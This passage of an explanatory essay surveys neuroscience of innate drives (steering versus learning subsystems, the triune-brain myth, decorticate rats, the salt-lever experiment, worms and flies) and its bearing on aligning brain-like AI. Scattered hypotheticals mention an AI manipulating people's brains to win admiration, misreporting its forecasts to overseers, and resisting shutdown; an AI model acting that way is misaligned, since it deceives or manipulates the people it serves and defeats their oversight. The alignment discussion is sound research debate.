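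He is very confident about the inherited detectors and the predictors and fairly confident about the lapse in attention, but he calls the particular circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy. He cites experiments in which rats free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it, but concedes that rats might just find a happy squeak rewarding. The preprint's third version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch". It is the most detailed answer to Sutskever's puzzle discussed here, but most of it still needs testing.

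### Could the same drives make an AI kind?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what might happen if programmers gave a brain-like AGI the rewards for sympathy and approval but not the two that concern enemies.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval counteracts this in humans. People want to be thought honest and considerate, and they come to take pride in respecting what others want, including a friend's wish to struggle through something difficult without help.

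But the desire for approval may restrain an agent only when others have roughly as much power as it does. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than anyone around it might have no realistic chance of getting caught. It might also discover that the surest way to win people's admiration is to alter their brains.

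On the other side, Byrnes argues that pride can work without a real audience. People sometimes behave well because of how they would look to Jesus or to a favourite cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. Yet people who are isolated or hold unchecked power do sometimes go badly wrong. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble. But one ruler is weak evidence, and Lee still had to live among people who could think badly of him.

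Another design question is whom the AI would sympathise with. The detectors humans have for other people are so imprecise that some of us worry about teddy bears while others ignore the suffering of slaves. An AI that cared too widely might spend resources on toys, and one that cared too narrowly might regard people much as people regard bacteria. Byrnes treats human instincts as a starting point and doesn't recommend copying them exactly, partly because an AGI would not grow up in a human body or at human speed.

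### Marblestone's case for studying the circuits

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, whom Patel interviewed, wants this kind of work done on a much larger scale. In the magazine Asterisk, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but have hardly explored the possible training signals. Simple AI methods with enormous computing power have tended to beat hand-crafted ones, a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson". Marblestone hopes for a "sweet lesson" from neuroscience about how evolution built training signals into the brain.

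His best evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward signal therefore depends on something the bird has learned, which is the step in Byrnes's model that seems hardest to believe. This doesn't show that human shame works in the same way, because comparing a song with a memory is far easier than comparing a remark with a social standard.

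The hypothalamus also seems to shape social motives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact once it ends. Marblestone also takes some encouragement from atlases of brain cell types, which the next section discusses.

He would like researchers to compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, and to find out which learned patterns the predictors pick up when an animal treats another as a friend. He thinks Hinton's idea about maternal instinct could become a research programme like this. It would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years. Byrnes guesses, without much confidence, that superintelligent brain-like AGI is between 5 and 25 years away, so the results might come too late. Marblestone also warns that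 even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

### How closely are adult values tied to innate reward?

Beren Millidge, another researcher linking neuroscience to alignment, doubts that innate reward matters as much as Byrnes believes. He thinks adult values are mostly learned, many of them through language and culture, and are only loosely tied to innate reward. For example, a woman might give up meat at nineteen after reading a book and avoid it for fifty years, though the smell of bacon still makes her mouth water. It is hard to see how her principle serves her appetite.

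Byrnes agrees that adult goals are full of learned content, but argues that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If the bakery's cake lost its taste, the value the man places on a slice would fall from 10 to 5 on his next visit, then to 2.5 and 1.25. A principle that no innate reward supported should fade too. So something must be sustaining the vegetarian's principle, perhaps sympathy for animals, her friends' good opinion, or pride in her consistency. In humans a thought can be rewarding by itself, so all of this can happen when she is alone.

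The same reasoning counts against the idea that learning alone produces empathy. A predictor trained on your own pain might at first respond to a friend's. But a friend's stubbed toe doesn't hurt you, so without a dedicated circuit, the predictor should learn to tell the two apart.

An experiment by psychologists at the University of Southern California seems to conflict with this reply. They linked another person's joy to a reward for the participants, who came to care more about that person. According to USC Dornsife, the attachment stayed strong after the rewards stopped. Byrnes could answer that by then the participants felt sympathy, which made the other person's happiness rewarding in itself. That may be correct, but if every lasting value counts as evidence of some hidden reward, no lasting value could count against his view. To test the claim, researchers would need to find the proposed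 circuits and see whether people or animals gradually lose the values that supposedly depend on these circuits when the circuits stop working.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope start from assumptions closer to Byrnes's. Their shard theory also assumes a cortex that learns from scratch and fairly simple innate rewards. Each rewarded experience strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it in that setting. Over time this builds many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each active only in some situations. A boy whose grandmother gives him sweets may end up with one shard that leads him to seek sweets and another that makes him look forward to her visits. On this theory, the genome doesn't have to specify grandmothers for this to happen, and it may not have to specify an elaborate social circuit either.

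All three agree that the genome can't refer to a learned concept, but they differ over how much it must supply instead. Byrnes thinks humans have dozens of innate drives, including complicated social ones, and he takes as evidence that people from the same culture can have very different social motives. That suggests inborn differences matter, but these might be differences in something simple, such as how strongly eye contact arouses a person. Byrnes himself uses that kind of difference to explain why some autistic people care relatively little about being admired.

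The answer affects where AI developers should put their effort. If simple rewards and the right experiences are enough to produce kindness, developers can ignore the hypothalamus and focus on what a system encounters in training and in what order. If Byrnes is right, the same experiences would produce a different character in a system without the social circuits, much as growing up among kind people doesn't always give a sociopath a conscience.

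Evolutionary psychologists object from the opposite direction. Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because their tradition holds that it is full of evolved modules. If the subject matter of some cortical circuits is innate, the genome might be able to attach a motive to them directly and rely less on the bridge of predictors. Byrnes acknowledges this disagreement and says that computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition tend to agree with him.

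### A different kind of AI

Byrnes also insists that his model doesn't describe today's language models. He says they get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitation, because a system that has learned to predict what a person would write next can simply write it. He regards this as unlike anything in biology, including the way people copy one another.

If every reward were zero, MuZero would do nothing sensible. A language model fresh from pretraining has never received a reward, yet it can write a moving appeal for justice because people have written many. The rule that nothing happens without steering signals therefore doesn't apply to it. Developers later train such models with rewards, which affect how the models behave, but by then the models already resemble a person in many ways.

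Byrnes accepts that imitation makes language models easier to align, but thinks it also limits what they can do. In early 2026 he gave the example of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue over several years with no human help, and judged that language models were far from able to do this. People have done such things, and over thousands of years they built languages, sciences and economies without a more intelligent being assigning them the tasks. An algorithm that works like the brain could in principle do the same, so he expects someone to build one, and he expects that the good behavior of chatbots will then offer little reassurance.

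Many AI researchers disagree. Marblestone reports their view that large enough language models may not need continuous learning or a separate model of the world, and says that if they are right, Byrnes's account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Developers could also take an intermediate approach, starting with a language model and then letting it learn from a reward signal for as long as it is in use. Byrnes's warning about the reward function would apply to such a system, although it would begin with a great deal of human knowledge and habit that a newborn's cortex lacks.

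## Does the cortex take direction from older brain structures?

Patel, Musk, Hawkins and Byrnes all assume that structures deep in the brain supply motives to the cortex. Musk and Hawkins also say that a clever new brain grew on top of a crude old one. That is wrong, but the shared assumption could still be right.

### The triune brain

Paul MacLean gave the story its best-known form, which divided the human forebrain into three layers. The deepest, which he traced to reptiles, handled movement and basic life functions. The limbic system, which he traced to early mammals, added emotion, and the neocortex added reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes him comparing the layers to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time.

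Neuroscientists who compare the brains of different species reject this, because the layers did not appear one after another. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) reconstructs the actual sequence. Our ancestors before the first fish were small worm-like swimmers with a nerve tube along the back. The front end of the tube sensed light and chemicals and released hormones, and most of it later became the hypothalamus. In early vertebrates, part of this front region expanded and guided the search for food by smell. This expanded part, the telencephalon, already held forerunners of the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and the cortex. Much later, in mammals, one portion of it grew enormously and became the neocortex. In Cisek's account, the neocortex is an outgrowth of the hypothalamic region, though he admits that this view is unfamiliar.

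Much of the evidence comes from lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago. Lampreys have several higher brain structures that zoologists, according to *Lampreys and spinal cord regeneration*, once thought they lacked. A lamprey's telencephalon has an area that maps what the eyes see, areas for touch, and a motor area where a small electric current sets off a range of movements. Cisek acknowledges that lampreys could have evolved these areas separately, but he thinks lampreys and mammals more likely inherited them from a shared ancestor, because the areas' wiring and chemical messengers also match.

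*A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, which compares lamprey brain cells with those of mice and other jawed vertebrates, concludes that the ancestral vertebrate brain probably had no cerebellar cells. So Cisek says that "almost all" the basic pieces were present half a billion years ago, and dates the cerebellum somewhat later. None of MacLean's three layers depends on the cerebellum, so its later origin doesn't support his theory.

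Steffen and colleagues compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with different proportions rather than a new organ added on top. They also reject MacLean's idea that the brain's layers work fairly independently. When someone is frightened, for example, activity changes in the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system.

The theory has lasted much longer in psychology than in neuroscience. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen argued against it in their 2020 paper *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. Salon's *No, you don’t have a “lizard brain”* (2020) reports that they sampled 20 introductory psychology textbooks. Of the 14 that mentioned brain evolution, only two described it as specialists do. The researchers suspect that the mistake persists because it fits how people feel when an emotion overwhelms them, and because it resembles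 much older ideas about a conflict between reason and passion.

### Which alignment arguments depend on it

The cortex and the hypothalamus have been parts of one brain since the first vertebrates, and nothing in their history resembles a separate, more capable system joining an existing one. That history is therefore not a precedent for Musk's hope that AI could become a third layer. It would be one if the cortex had arrived late and settled peacefully on top of an older brain that was already in charge. Barak's comparison, in which the neocortex grew around the limbic system without replacing it, has the same problem.

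MacLean's theory gives little support to Musk's claim that the limbic system controls the cortex. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, MacLean thought that the cortex gained more and more influence over behaviour in "higher" animals.

Arguments about what the parts of the brain do now are stronger than arguments about which parts evolved first. Patel's argument requires only that the brainstem directs the cortex today. Hawkins's argument about maps and motives also doesn't depend on the words "old" and "new".

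Byrnes has thought about this more than the others, because his steering subsystem looks a lot like MacLean's reptilian brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he calls the triune theory "rubbish" and says his own division doesn't depend on it. He thinks the learning and steering subsystems are each more than half a billion years old. Even fruit flies have both. A smell reaches the fly's mushroom body, which learns, and also its lateral horn, which Byrnes counts as part of the steering subsystem. On his account, the size of the learning subsystem changed most as humans evolved. As evidence, he cites the telencephalon's share of total brain volume, since the telencephalon consists mostly of structures that learn.

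| Animal | Telencephalon's share of brain volume |
|---|---|
| Human | 87% |
| Chimpanzee | 79% |
| Certain parrots | 77% |
| Chicken | 51% |
| Crocodile | 45% |
| Frog | 22% |

Byrnes concludes that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour requires a very large learning subsystem. Parrots are only distantly related to apes, yet they come out almost level with chimpanzees in the table. But the table can't show whether the small remainder of the brain directs the learning subsystem. The human figures would be the same whether the hypothalamus and brainstem had kept control of a growing cortex or gradually lost it.

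### Animals without a cortex

If deep brain structures supply an animal's motives, an animal that grows up without a cortex should still have motives. Researchers at several laboratories have removed the cortex from newborn rodents and observed how the animals behaved later.

Young rats play by wrestling, and the winner often pins the loser on its back. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues paired rats that had both lost the whole cortex soon after birth. These rats pinned each other about half as often as normal rats did, and for less time. But they played just as vigorously, as measured by a platform that recorded their movements electronically, and their play looked essentially normal. Play is one of the seven emotional systems on Panksepp's list, which Sarma and Hay borrowed.

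*The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* explains that rats without a cortex can make all the usual play moves, and that they play at about the same ages as other rats. However, a rat needs its cortex, especially the front (prefrontal) part, to adjust its play to who its partner is and what the partner is doing. For example, a normal young male might play more gently with a dominant adult than with his brother.

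Mating is similar. Whishaw and Kolb (1985), in *The mating movements of male decorticate rats*, found that many of the movements were normal in males without a cortex. These males apparently still had the motive to mate, but their success depended heavily on the female, whose brain was intact and who controlled when the two came together.

The evidence on parental care is more mixed. In 1981 Michael Murphy, MacLean and Sue Hamilton reported that hamsters without a neocortex from birth grew up to mate and raise young. When the damage also included the cingulate cortex, which lies along the inner surface of each hemisphere, and tissue beneath it, the hamsters mothered their pups poorly and didn't develop play. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Panksepp's rats, though the species or the exact tissue removed may explain the difference. Still, parental care, one of the motives Hinton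 places his hopes in, may need some cortex.

In children born with hydranencephaly, fluid fills most of the space where the cortex would be. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families of such children at Disney World in 2004. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* recounts that the children giggled, although doctors often classify children with this condition as vegetative. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), Merker argues that a system in the upper brainstem brings together an animal's targets, possible actions and current needs. These children usually keep some patches of cortex, and nobody ran a controlled test at Disney World, so the observation is suggestive at most. Adults who lose most of their cortex generally stop doing anything on purpose, so the rat results may not apply to people.

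The rodent studies show that several motives can exist without a cortex, but not that the structures producing those motives direct the cortex in an intact animal. The surgery also left the striatum in place, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem, so the animals that played and mated had more than a hypothalamus and a brainstem.

### Switching a drive on

To test more directly whether older structures guide the cortex, researchers can activate neurons in the hypothalamus of an intact animal. Walter Hess did this with electrodes in awake cats from the 1920s onwards. At some sites the current made a calm cat arch its back, hiss and attack.

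Electrical stimulation is imprecise because the current affects every nerve fibre near the electrode's tip. In 1968 Elliot Valenstein and colleagues stimulated rats at a brain site where the current reliably made them eat, then removed the food and kept stimulating. Many of the rats began to drink or gnaw wood instead, and kept doing so in later tests with the same current. This suggests that the electrode had produced a general urge to do something with whatever was available, or had activated several drives at once.

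A newer method avoids much of this problem. Researchers use a virus to make one type of neuron sensitive to light, then switch those neurons on through an optical fibre. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson applied it to hypothalamic neurons that make a protein called AgRP and are normally active when a mouse is short of food. Switching on as few as 800 of them made well-fed mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no training, and they ate instead of drinking. In the same year Dayu Lin and colleagues in David Anderson's laboratory used light to switch on neurons in another part of the hypothalamus, and male mice attacked females, castrated males and an inflated rubber glove. The same stimulation was much less likely to start an attack while a male was mating, so the effect depended on what the mouse was already doing.

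Similar results exist for other drives. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists rodent studies in which particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like loneliness. It also cites surgical patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when a current passed through the midbrain or hypothalamus. Shame is the most surprising of these, because Sutskever was puzzled by how such a simple structure could have anything to do with social standing. The human reports are individual cases, and the current may also have reached fibres that run to other parts of the brain.

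These experiments come closest to showing that older brain structures direct the cortex. Activity in a few thousand cells makes a mouse attack a glove. But experimenters produce much stronger and more uniform activity than a mouse would normally have, in an empty cage where it has little else to do. The experiments show that such activity can drive behavior, but they aren't good evidence of how the brain usually controls it.

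### The salt lever

The genome could largely specify eating and fighting. Patel's argument holds only if a deep structure can direct something the animal has learned. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested this in an experiment published in 2013.

Researchers put rats in a chamber with two metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever appeared just before a tube squirted sugar water into the rat's mouth, and the other just before a squirt of intensely salty water, which the researchers compared to the Dead Sea. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and shrank away from the salt lever.

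Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that drain sodium from the body and create a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been short of salt before, and they had always found the salt solution disgusting. When the salt lever next slid out, they went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, though no squirt of solution followed.

The textbook formula in the previous section can't produce this result. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value *V* of −5, and each estimate still moves by half of the prediction error *δ*. No salt arrives during the test, so *r* is 0 and nothing follows. That makes *δ* = 0 − (−5) = 5, and *V* rises to −2.5. More trials would bring *V* close to 0 but never above it, yet the rats were attracted to the lever on the first trial.

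A small change to the formula fixes this. Let *s* be the learned forecast of how salty the next taste will be, and let *w* be what salt is worth to the body at the moment:

*V*(lever) = *w* × *s*

With *s* at 1 and *w* at −5, the lever is worth −5. If losing sodium changes *w* to +5, the lever is immediately worth +5, without the rat learning anything new. The rat learns *s* from experience, while *w* depends on the state of its body, which the hypothalamus and brainstem monitor. Byrnes's account allows for this because it has many predictors that forecast different things, and the steering subsystem can respond differently to a forecast of salt when the body needs salt.

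So the deep structures seem able to change the value of existing knowledge, as well as deliver rewards after the event. The experiment does not show where in the brain the two quantities come together. After the test, several areas of the rats' brains involved in reward had high levels of Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. One of these was the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, so the cortex may well take part in the revaluation. Salt is also an unusually favourable case, because rats are born with an appetite for it and a way to detect it. No equivalent experiment exists for a learned aim like getting out of debt.

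### Counting cell types

If evolution built many separate drives into the deep structures, these structures should be complicated to build, whereas a cortex that mostly learns could repeat one design. Catalogues of mouse brain cells allow a rough check. In 2023, several teams published whole-brain atlases that sorted neurons into thousands of types by which genes each cell was using. The greatest variety was in the hypothalamus, the thalamus, the brainstem and the pallidum (part of the basal ganglia). The regions with the most neurons, such as the cortex and cerebellum, mostly repeat the same types with modest local differences, although in the 2000s the neuroscientist Richard Masland had estimated that the cortex alone might contain about a thousand types.

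Chen and Macosko of the Broad Institute, who helped produce one of the atlases, offer an interpretation based on Byrnes's division into learning and steering, in a February 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A learning system can improve by adding more copies of the same parts, much as AI developers add parameters to a model, but a steering system needs a new circuit for each new job. The circuit for swallowing, for example, must control dozens of muscles in the right order and take account of breathing so that food doesn't go down the windpipe.

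They express the difference as a power law, in which the number of cell types in a region grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is well below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. If the exponents were 0.3 and 1.1, for example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about twice as many cell types if it were a learning region, and more than twelve times as many if it were a steering region.

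The pattern is real and fits Byrnes's model well, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing. The fit also depends on which regions they count as steering. They include the pallidum, whereas Byrnes's steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The thalamus is as varied as the steering regions, but it mainly passes signals to and from the cortex.

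The variety of cell types in the brainstem also doesn't show that it directs the cortex. The brainstem has to run the heart, the lungs, the gut and the muscles of the face, and it would need many kinds of cells for that even if it had no influence on the cortex.

Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because its objectives are too simple. They argue that language models have grown as the cortex did, by repetition, but developers add the steering afterwards by training the model on human ratings, whereas evolution built a large set of drives that keep one another in check. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the cell counts don't test it, and Chen and Macosko acknowledge that people still eat too much sugar despite having so many drives.

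### Signals from the cortex

The cortex also has a good deal of influence over older structures. In 1998 Dost Öngür, Xu An and Joseph Price traced nerve fibres in macaques and found that the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex sends many of them directly to the hypothalamus. Steffen and colleagues describe a proposal that regions at the front of the cortex predict what the body is about to need and pass these predictions on through the amygdala, the hypothalamus and other structures, which adjust hormones, heart rate and immune activity before the need arises.

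In 2015 Yiming Chen and colleagues in Zachary Knight's laboratory recorded from AgRP neurons, the cells in the hypothalamus that drive feeding, in hungry mice. The neurons quietened within seconds when the mice saw and smelled food, before they had eaten any. If the food was out of reach, the activity came back. The signal that drives feeding therefore responds to an expectation of food as well as to an empty stomach. The recordings don't show how much of that expectation came from the cortex, but they don't fit well with the idea that the hypothalamus simply directs the cortex.

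The deep structures also change. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank alter the strength of different drives. Rank depends on how an animal has fared against others, which it has to recognize and remember, so what it learns can presumably change its drives.

### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The best-known evidence that the cortex takes part in motivation comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man, later known as "Elliot", who had lost much of this area when a brain tumour was removed. His IQ was still well above average, and he could discuss ethical and financial problems sensibly. But he lost his savings in a bad business partnership, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because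 he went over the menu, seating and atmosphere of each one. Sutskever described a patient like this to Patel as someone who had lost his emotions.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the ventromedial cortex revives the bodily feelings that went with similar options in the past, such as a tightening stomach. These feelings rule out most of the bad options before the person starts to reason. Elliot could reason about every restaurant in town, but none felt better or worse to him than another.

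His colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game to test this. Players draw from four decks. Each card from the two bad decks wins $100, but occasional losses add up to $1,250 over every ten cards. Each card from the two good decks wins only $50, but losses add up to only $250 over every ten cards.

- Ten cards from a bad deck: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
- Ten cards from a good deck: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

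Healthy players drift towards the good decks, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with the bad ones. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients did not sweat in anticipation of these draws.

Later experiments suggested other explanations for both results. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that most could already say which decks were better by the time they favoured them, so they may have been acting on knowledge rather than a hunch. In the original game, the bad decks look excellent at first because the big losses come later, so players have to give up an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved some of the losses to the start in 2005, patients with ventromedial damage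 played as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients had trouble revising a value they had already learned.

Such patients do still have emotions. In a 2007 study, Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had some of them play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks like too much anger rather than too little. All these studies were small, and injuries and tumours don't follow the borders of brain areas. Nobody has shown that a person can lose all emotion and keep everything else.

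The two explanations have different implications for the comparison with AI. If Damasio is right, a cortex without signals from the body can keep listing options but chooses badly, which fits Hawkins's claim that a map has no preferences. If Fellows and Farah are right, part of the cortex works out what things are currently worth, so the thinking and wanting parts of the brain overlap. Under either explanation, Elliot could no longer manage his life even though his hypothalamus and brainstem were intact. They could presumably still make him hungry, but that wasn't enough to get him to a restaurant without the damaged part of his cortex.

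### Going without food

People can also act against a drive that is working normally. Hundreds of millions of Muslims go without food and water from dawn to sunset during Ramadan. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death over 46 to 73 days, although they had meals within reach the whole time.

The hunger strike shows that hunger doesn't dictate behaviour, but it doesn't show that the cortex overruled the deep structures with a purpose of its own. The prisoners were loyal to their friends, hated the government and knew that their community would honour them. Byrnes would say that all of these motives come from innate social drives, which outweighed hunger with the help of a plan. This is plausible, but the strikers' behaviour doesn't establish it, since they would have acted the same way if the cortex could generate a final motive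 by itself. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need someone who starved for a cause that no social drive could support, and it's hard to imagine how they would recognise such a person.

Other drives are much harder for the cortex to override. No one can commit suicide by holding their breath. The urge to breathe becomes overwhelming within a few minutes at most, and anyone who resists until they faint starts breathing again, because the brainstem can control breathing without the cortex. Perhaps hunger is easier to resist because starvation takes weeks to kill, so an animal that could put off eating while it hunted or looked after its young often did better. Putting off breathing had no comparable benefit.

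### Command, reward, constrain or bargain

Deep brain structures command the body directly when a person breathes or swallows, or when a mouse runs from a looming shadow. They influence plans without commanding them, because a hungry person can still wait, fast or starve, and the hypothalamus can't specify a plan.

"Constrain" describes some of the remaining cases. A person who stays awake for three days will fall asleep even if they intend to stay awake. But a constraint only rules out behavior, and the salt-starved rats did something new and energetic because their bodies' need for sodium had made the lever attractive.

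Calling what happens in the dieter and the hunger striker a "bargain" allows for influence in both directions, but it also assumes two parties who each want something. The studies show that drives compete with one another and that the cortex affects which of them wins. They don't show that the cortex wants anything itself, which is the point that Hawkins and his critics dispute.

That leaves "reward", which fits best if it includes changing how much an animal values something before getting it. In that sense it covers the salt lever, the mice that ate when their AgRP neurons were switched on, and much of Elliot's trouble. It is also looser than Patel's "directive", as Cisek's description of how an animal chooses shows. The hypothalamus affects whether an animal feeds or rests, the midbrain whether it approaches or flees, and the basal ganglia probably whether it walks or reaches. The cortex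 settles which fruit to reach for. Cisek concludes that the brain has no single decision-making system, so no single part of it directs the whole animal.

This result gives Patel's hope mixed support. A fairly simple structure can make a learned thing attractive to a much more complicated one without understanding it, but it relies on forecasts from the learning parts of the brain. Sodium loss could make the lever attractive only because the rat had correctly learned that the lever meant salt. People who wanted to steer an AI this way would need its forecasts to be both accurate and honestly reported, and an AI, unlike a rat, might have a reason to misreport them.

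## Do motives change as nervous systems grow?

Losing sodium changed what a rat wanted without making it any cleverer. It is harder to find out whether making an animal cleverer would change what it wants. Ideally, researchers would take two identical animals, improve only one's ability to learn and plan, and then check whether it had a motive the other lacked. Nobody has managed this, so the evidence comes from cruder experiments and from comparisons between animals.

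A drive shared by animals with very different capacities probably doesn't need much capacity. If animals with similar capacities want different things, as male and female elephants do in Zador and LeCun's example, something other than capacity must explain the difference. These comparisons can't rule out that a larger brain also adds new motives.

Hunger is the clearest shared drive. A worm, a mouse and a person all look for food when they are short of it, though their methods differ. They also share some of the chemistry. The AgRP neurons that make mice eat also release a signalling molecule called neuropeptide Y. The worm has a receptor, NPR-1, which *Neuropeptide GPCRs in C. elegans* describes as similar to the vertebrate receptors for this molecule.

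### Worms that crowd together

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. On a laboratory dish with a patch of bacteria to eat, some strains scatter and feed alone, while others crowd together. *Natural variation in a neuropeptide Y receptor homolog modifies social behavior* (de Bono and Bargmann, 1998) traced the difference to the gene for a receptor called NPR-1. The two versions of the receptor differ in one amino acid. A crowding strain began to feed alone when it was given the version found in solitary worms.

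This looked like one tiny genetic change making a social animal solitary, but later work changed that interpretation. *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1* (Andersen, Bloom and colleagues, 2014) explains that the solitary version arose in captivity, between about 1951, when the strain came from Bristol, and 1969. All known wild strains have the crowding version. The crowding worms also seem to be mainly seeking air with less oxygen. Most of the dish is at about 21% oxygen, but the edge of the bacterial patch is at about 10%, so worms that avoid high oxygen meet there. If the whole dish is at 10%, they spread out.

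The gene did change what the worms sought, though they sought air more than company. Haskell, Palo and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Social Feeding Behaviors and Interactions Among Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, note that touch and pheromones (chemical signals between animals) also affect crowding, so company may still play a part. Keeping the worms at 10% oxygen is the same kind of test as changing an AI's task to see whether it still resists shutdown.

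Haskell and colleagues also watched 12 related species feed. Some crowded together a lot and one hardly did, and close relatives were not especially alike in this. They presumably all have similarly small nervous systems, so this feeding habit can evolve a lot while capacity stays much the same.

### How a worm learns to dislike a smell

A worm with only 302 neurons can change its preferences. In *Functional Organization of a Neural Network for Aversive Olfactory Learning*, Ha, Hendricks and colleagues (2010) gave worms a choice between the smells of a harmless bacterium and one that makes them ill. Untrained worms prefer the smell of the harmful bacterium, but they lose this preference after eating it for four to six hours.

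The worms swam in tiny drops while the air above them switched between the two smells. A swimming worm turns less often when it likes what it smells. If *H* is its rate of turning in the harmless smell and *P* its rate in the harmful one, its preference for the harmful smell is

(*H* − *P*) / (*H* + *P*)

A worm that turned 0.2 times a second in the harmless smell and 0.1 times in the harmful one would score about 0.33. If training raised its turning rate in the harmful smell to 0.2, it would score zero.

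Ha and colleagues then used a laser to destroy one type of neuron at a time. Worms without RIA neurons had the usual preference for the harmful smell, but kept it even after the smell had made them ill. Worms without AIZ neurons had no initial preference, yet still learned to avoid the harmful smell. The original preference and the ability to change it therefore rely partly on different neurons.

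When the worms smelled the harmful bacterium for six hours while eating the harmless one, their preference didn't change. To learn to dislike the harmful one, they had to swallow it. They also needed serotonin, which a pair of neurons called ADF uses to signal that something is bad. So their new dislike depended on an innate response to illness, much as, in Byrnes's account, a liking for cake depends on an innate response to sweetness.

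Innate and learned behaviours aren't completely separate. *Dissection of a sensorimotor circuit underlying pathogen aversion in C. elegans* describes a single chain of neurons that makes worms back away both from an odour they dislike from birth and from bacteria they have learned to avoid.

### Flies with less ability to learn

Researchers can't yet give an animal more capacity without changing anything else, but they can take some away. *Associative odor learning in Drosophila abolished by chemical ablation of mushroom bodies* (de Belle and Heisenberg, 1994) describes feeding newly hatched fruit fly larvae a chemical that kills the four cells from which the mushroom bodies grow. The adults behaved normally in most respects. They could smell, react to electric shocks and move well, but they couldn't learn to associate a particular odour with a shock. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*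 adds that flies treated this way still avoid odours that flies naturally dislike.

Like the rats that played without a cortex, fruit flies without mushroom bodies kept their drives but lost much of their ability to learn. Male fruit flies normally court virgin females less after a bad experience with females that have already mated. In *Mushroom Body Ablation Impairs Short-Term Memory And Long-Term Memory Of Courtship Conditioning* (1999), males without mushroom bodies also learned to hold back, but within half an hour they were courting as eagerly as before, while normal males were still holding back after an hour.

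The fly's brain doesn't divide as cleanly as Byrnes suggests into a mushroom body that learns and a lateral horn that steers. In *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers*, Dolan, Belliart-Guérin and colleagues (2018) studied a few lateral horn neurons that receive signals from the mushroom body. They used a protein that silences neurons when the fly is warm, so they could train flies normally and then switch these neurons off for the test. A day after repeated training that paired an odour with a shock, flies with the neurons switched off did not avoid the odour. Flies also need these neurons for their unlearned attraction to some odours.

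The mushroom body also plays a part in innate behaviour, according to *Innate and learned odor-guided behaviors utilize distinct molecular signaling pathways*. These findings make it risky to call a motive innate or learned based only on where in the brain it appears. They don't refute Byrnes, who expects the two subsystems to exchange signals constantly.

### Changing a motive directly

Several experiments have changed what an animal pursues without obviously making it more or less intelligent. A male fruit fly courts by tapping and tilting (Khamsi 2005, *Fruitflies tap in to their gay side*). This routine depends on the gene *fruitless*, and male and female cells edit the gene's RNA message differently. In 2005 Ebru Demir and Barry Dickson engineered females whose cells edited it the male way. The Panda's Thumb's *fornicating female fruitless flies* (2005) quotes their finding that these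 otherwise normal females courted other females.

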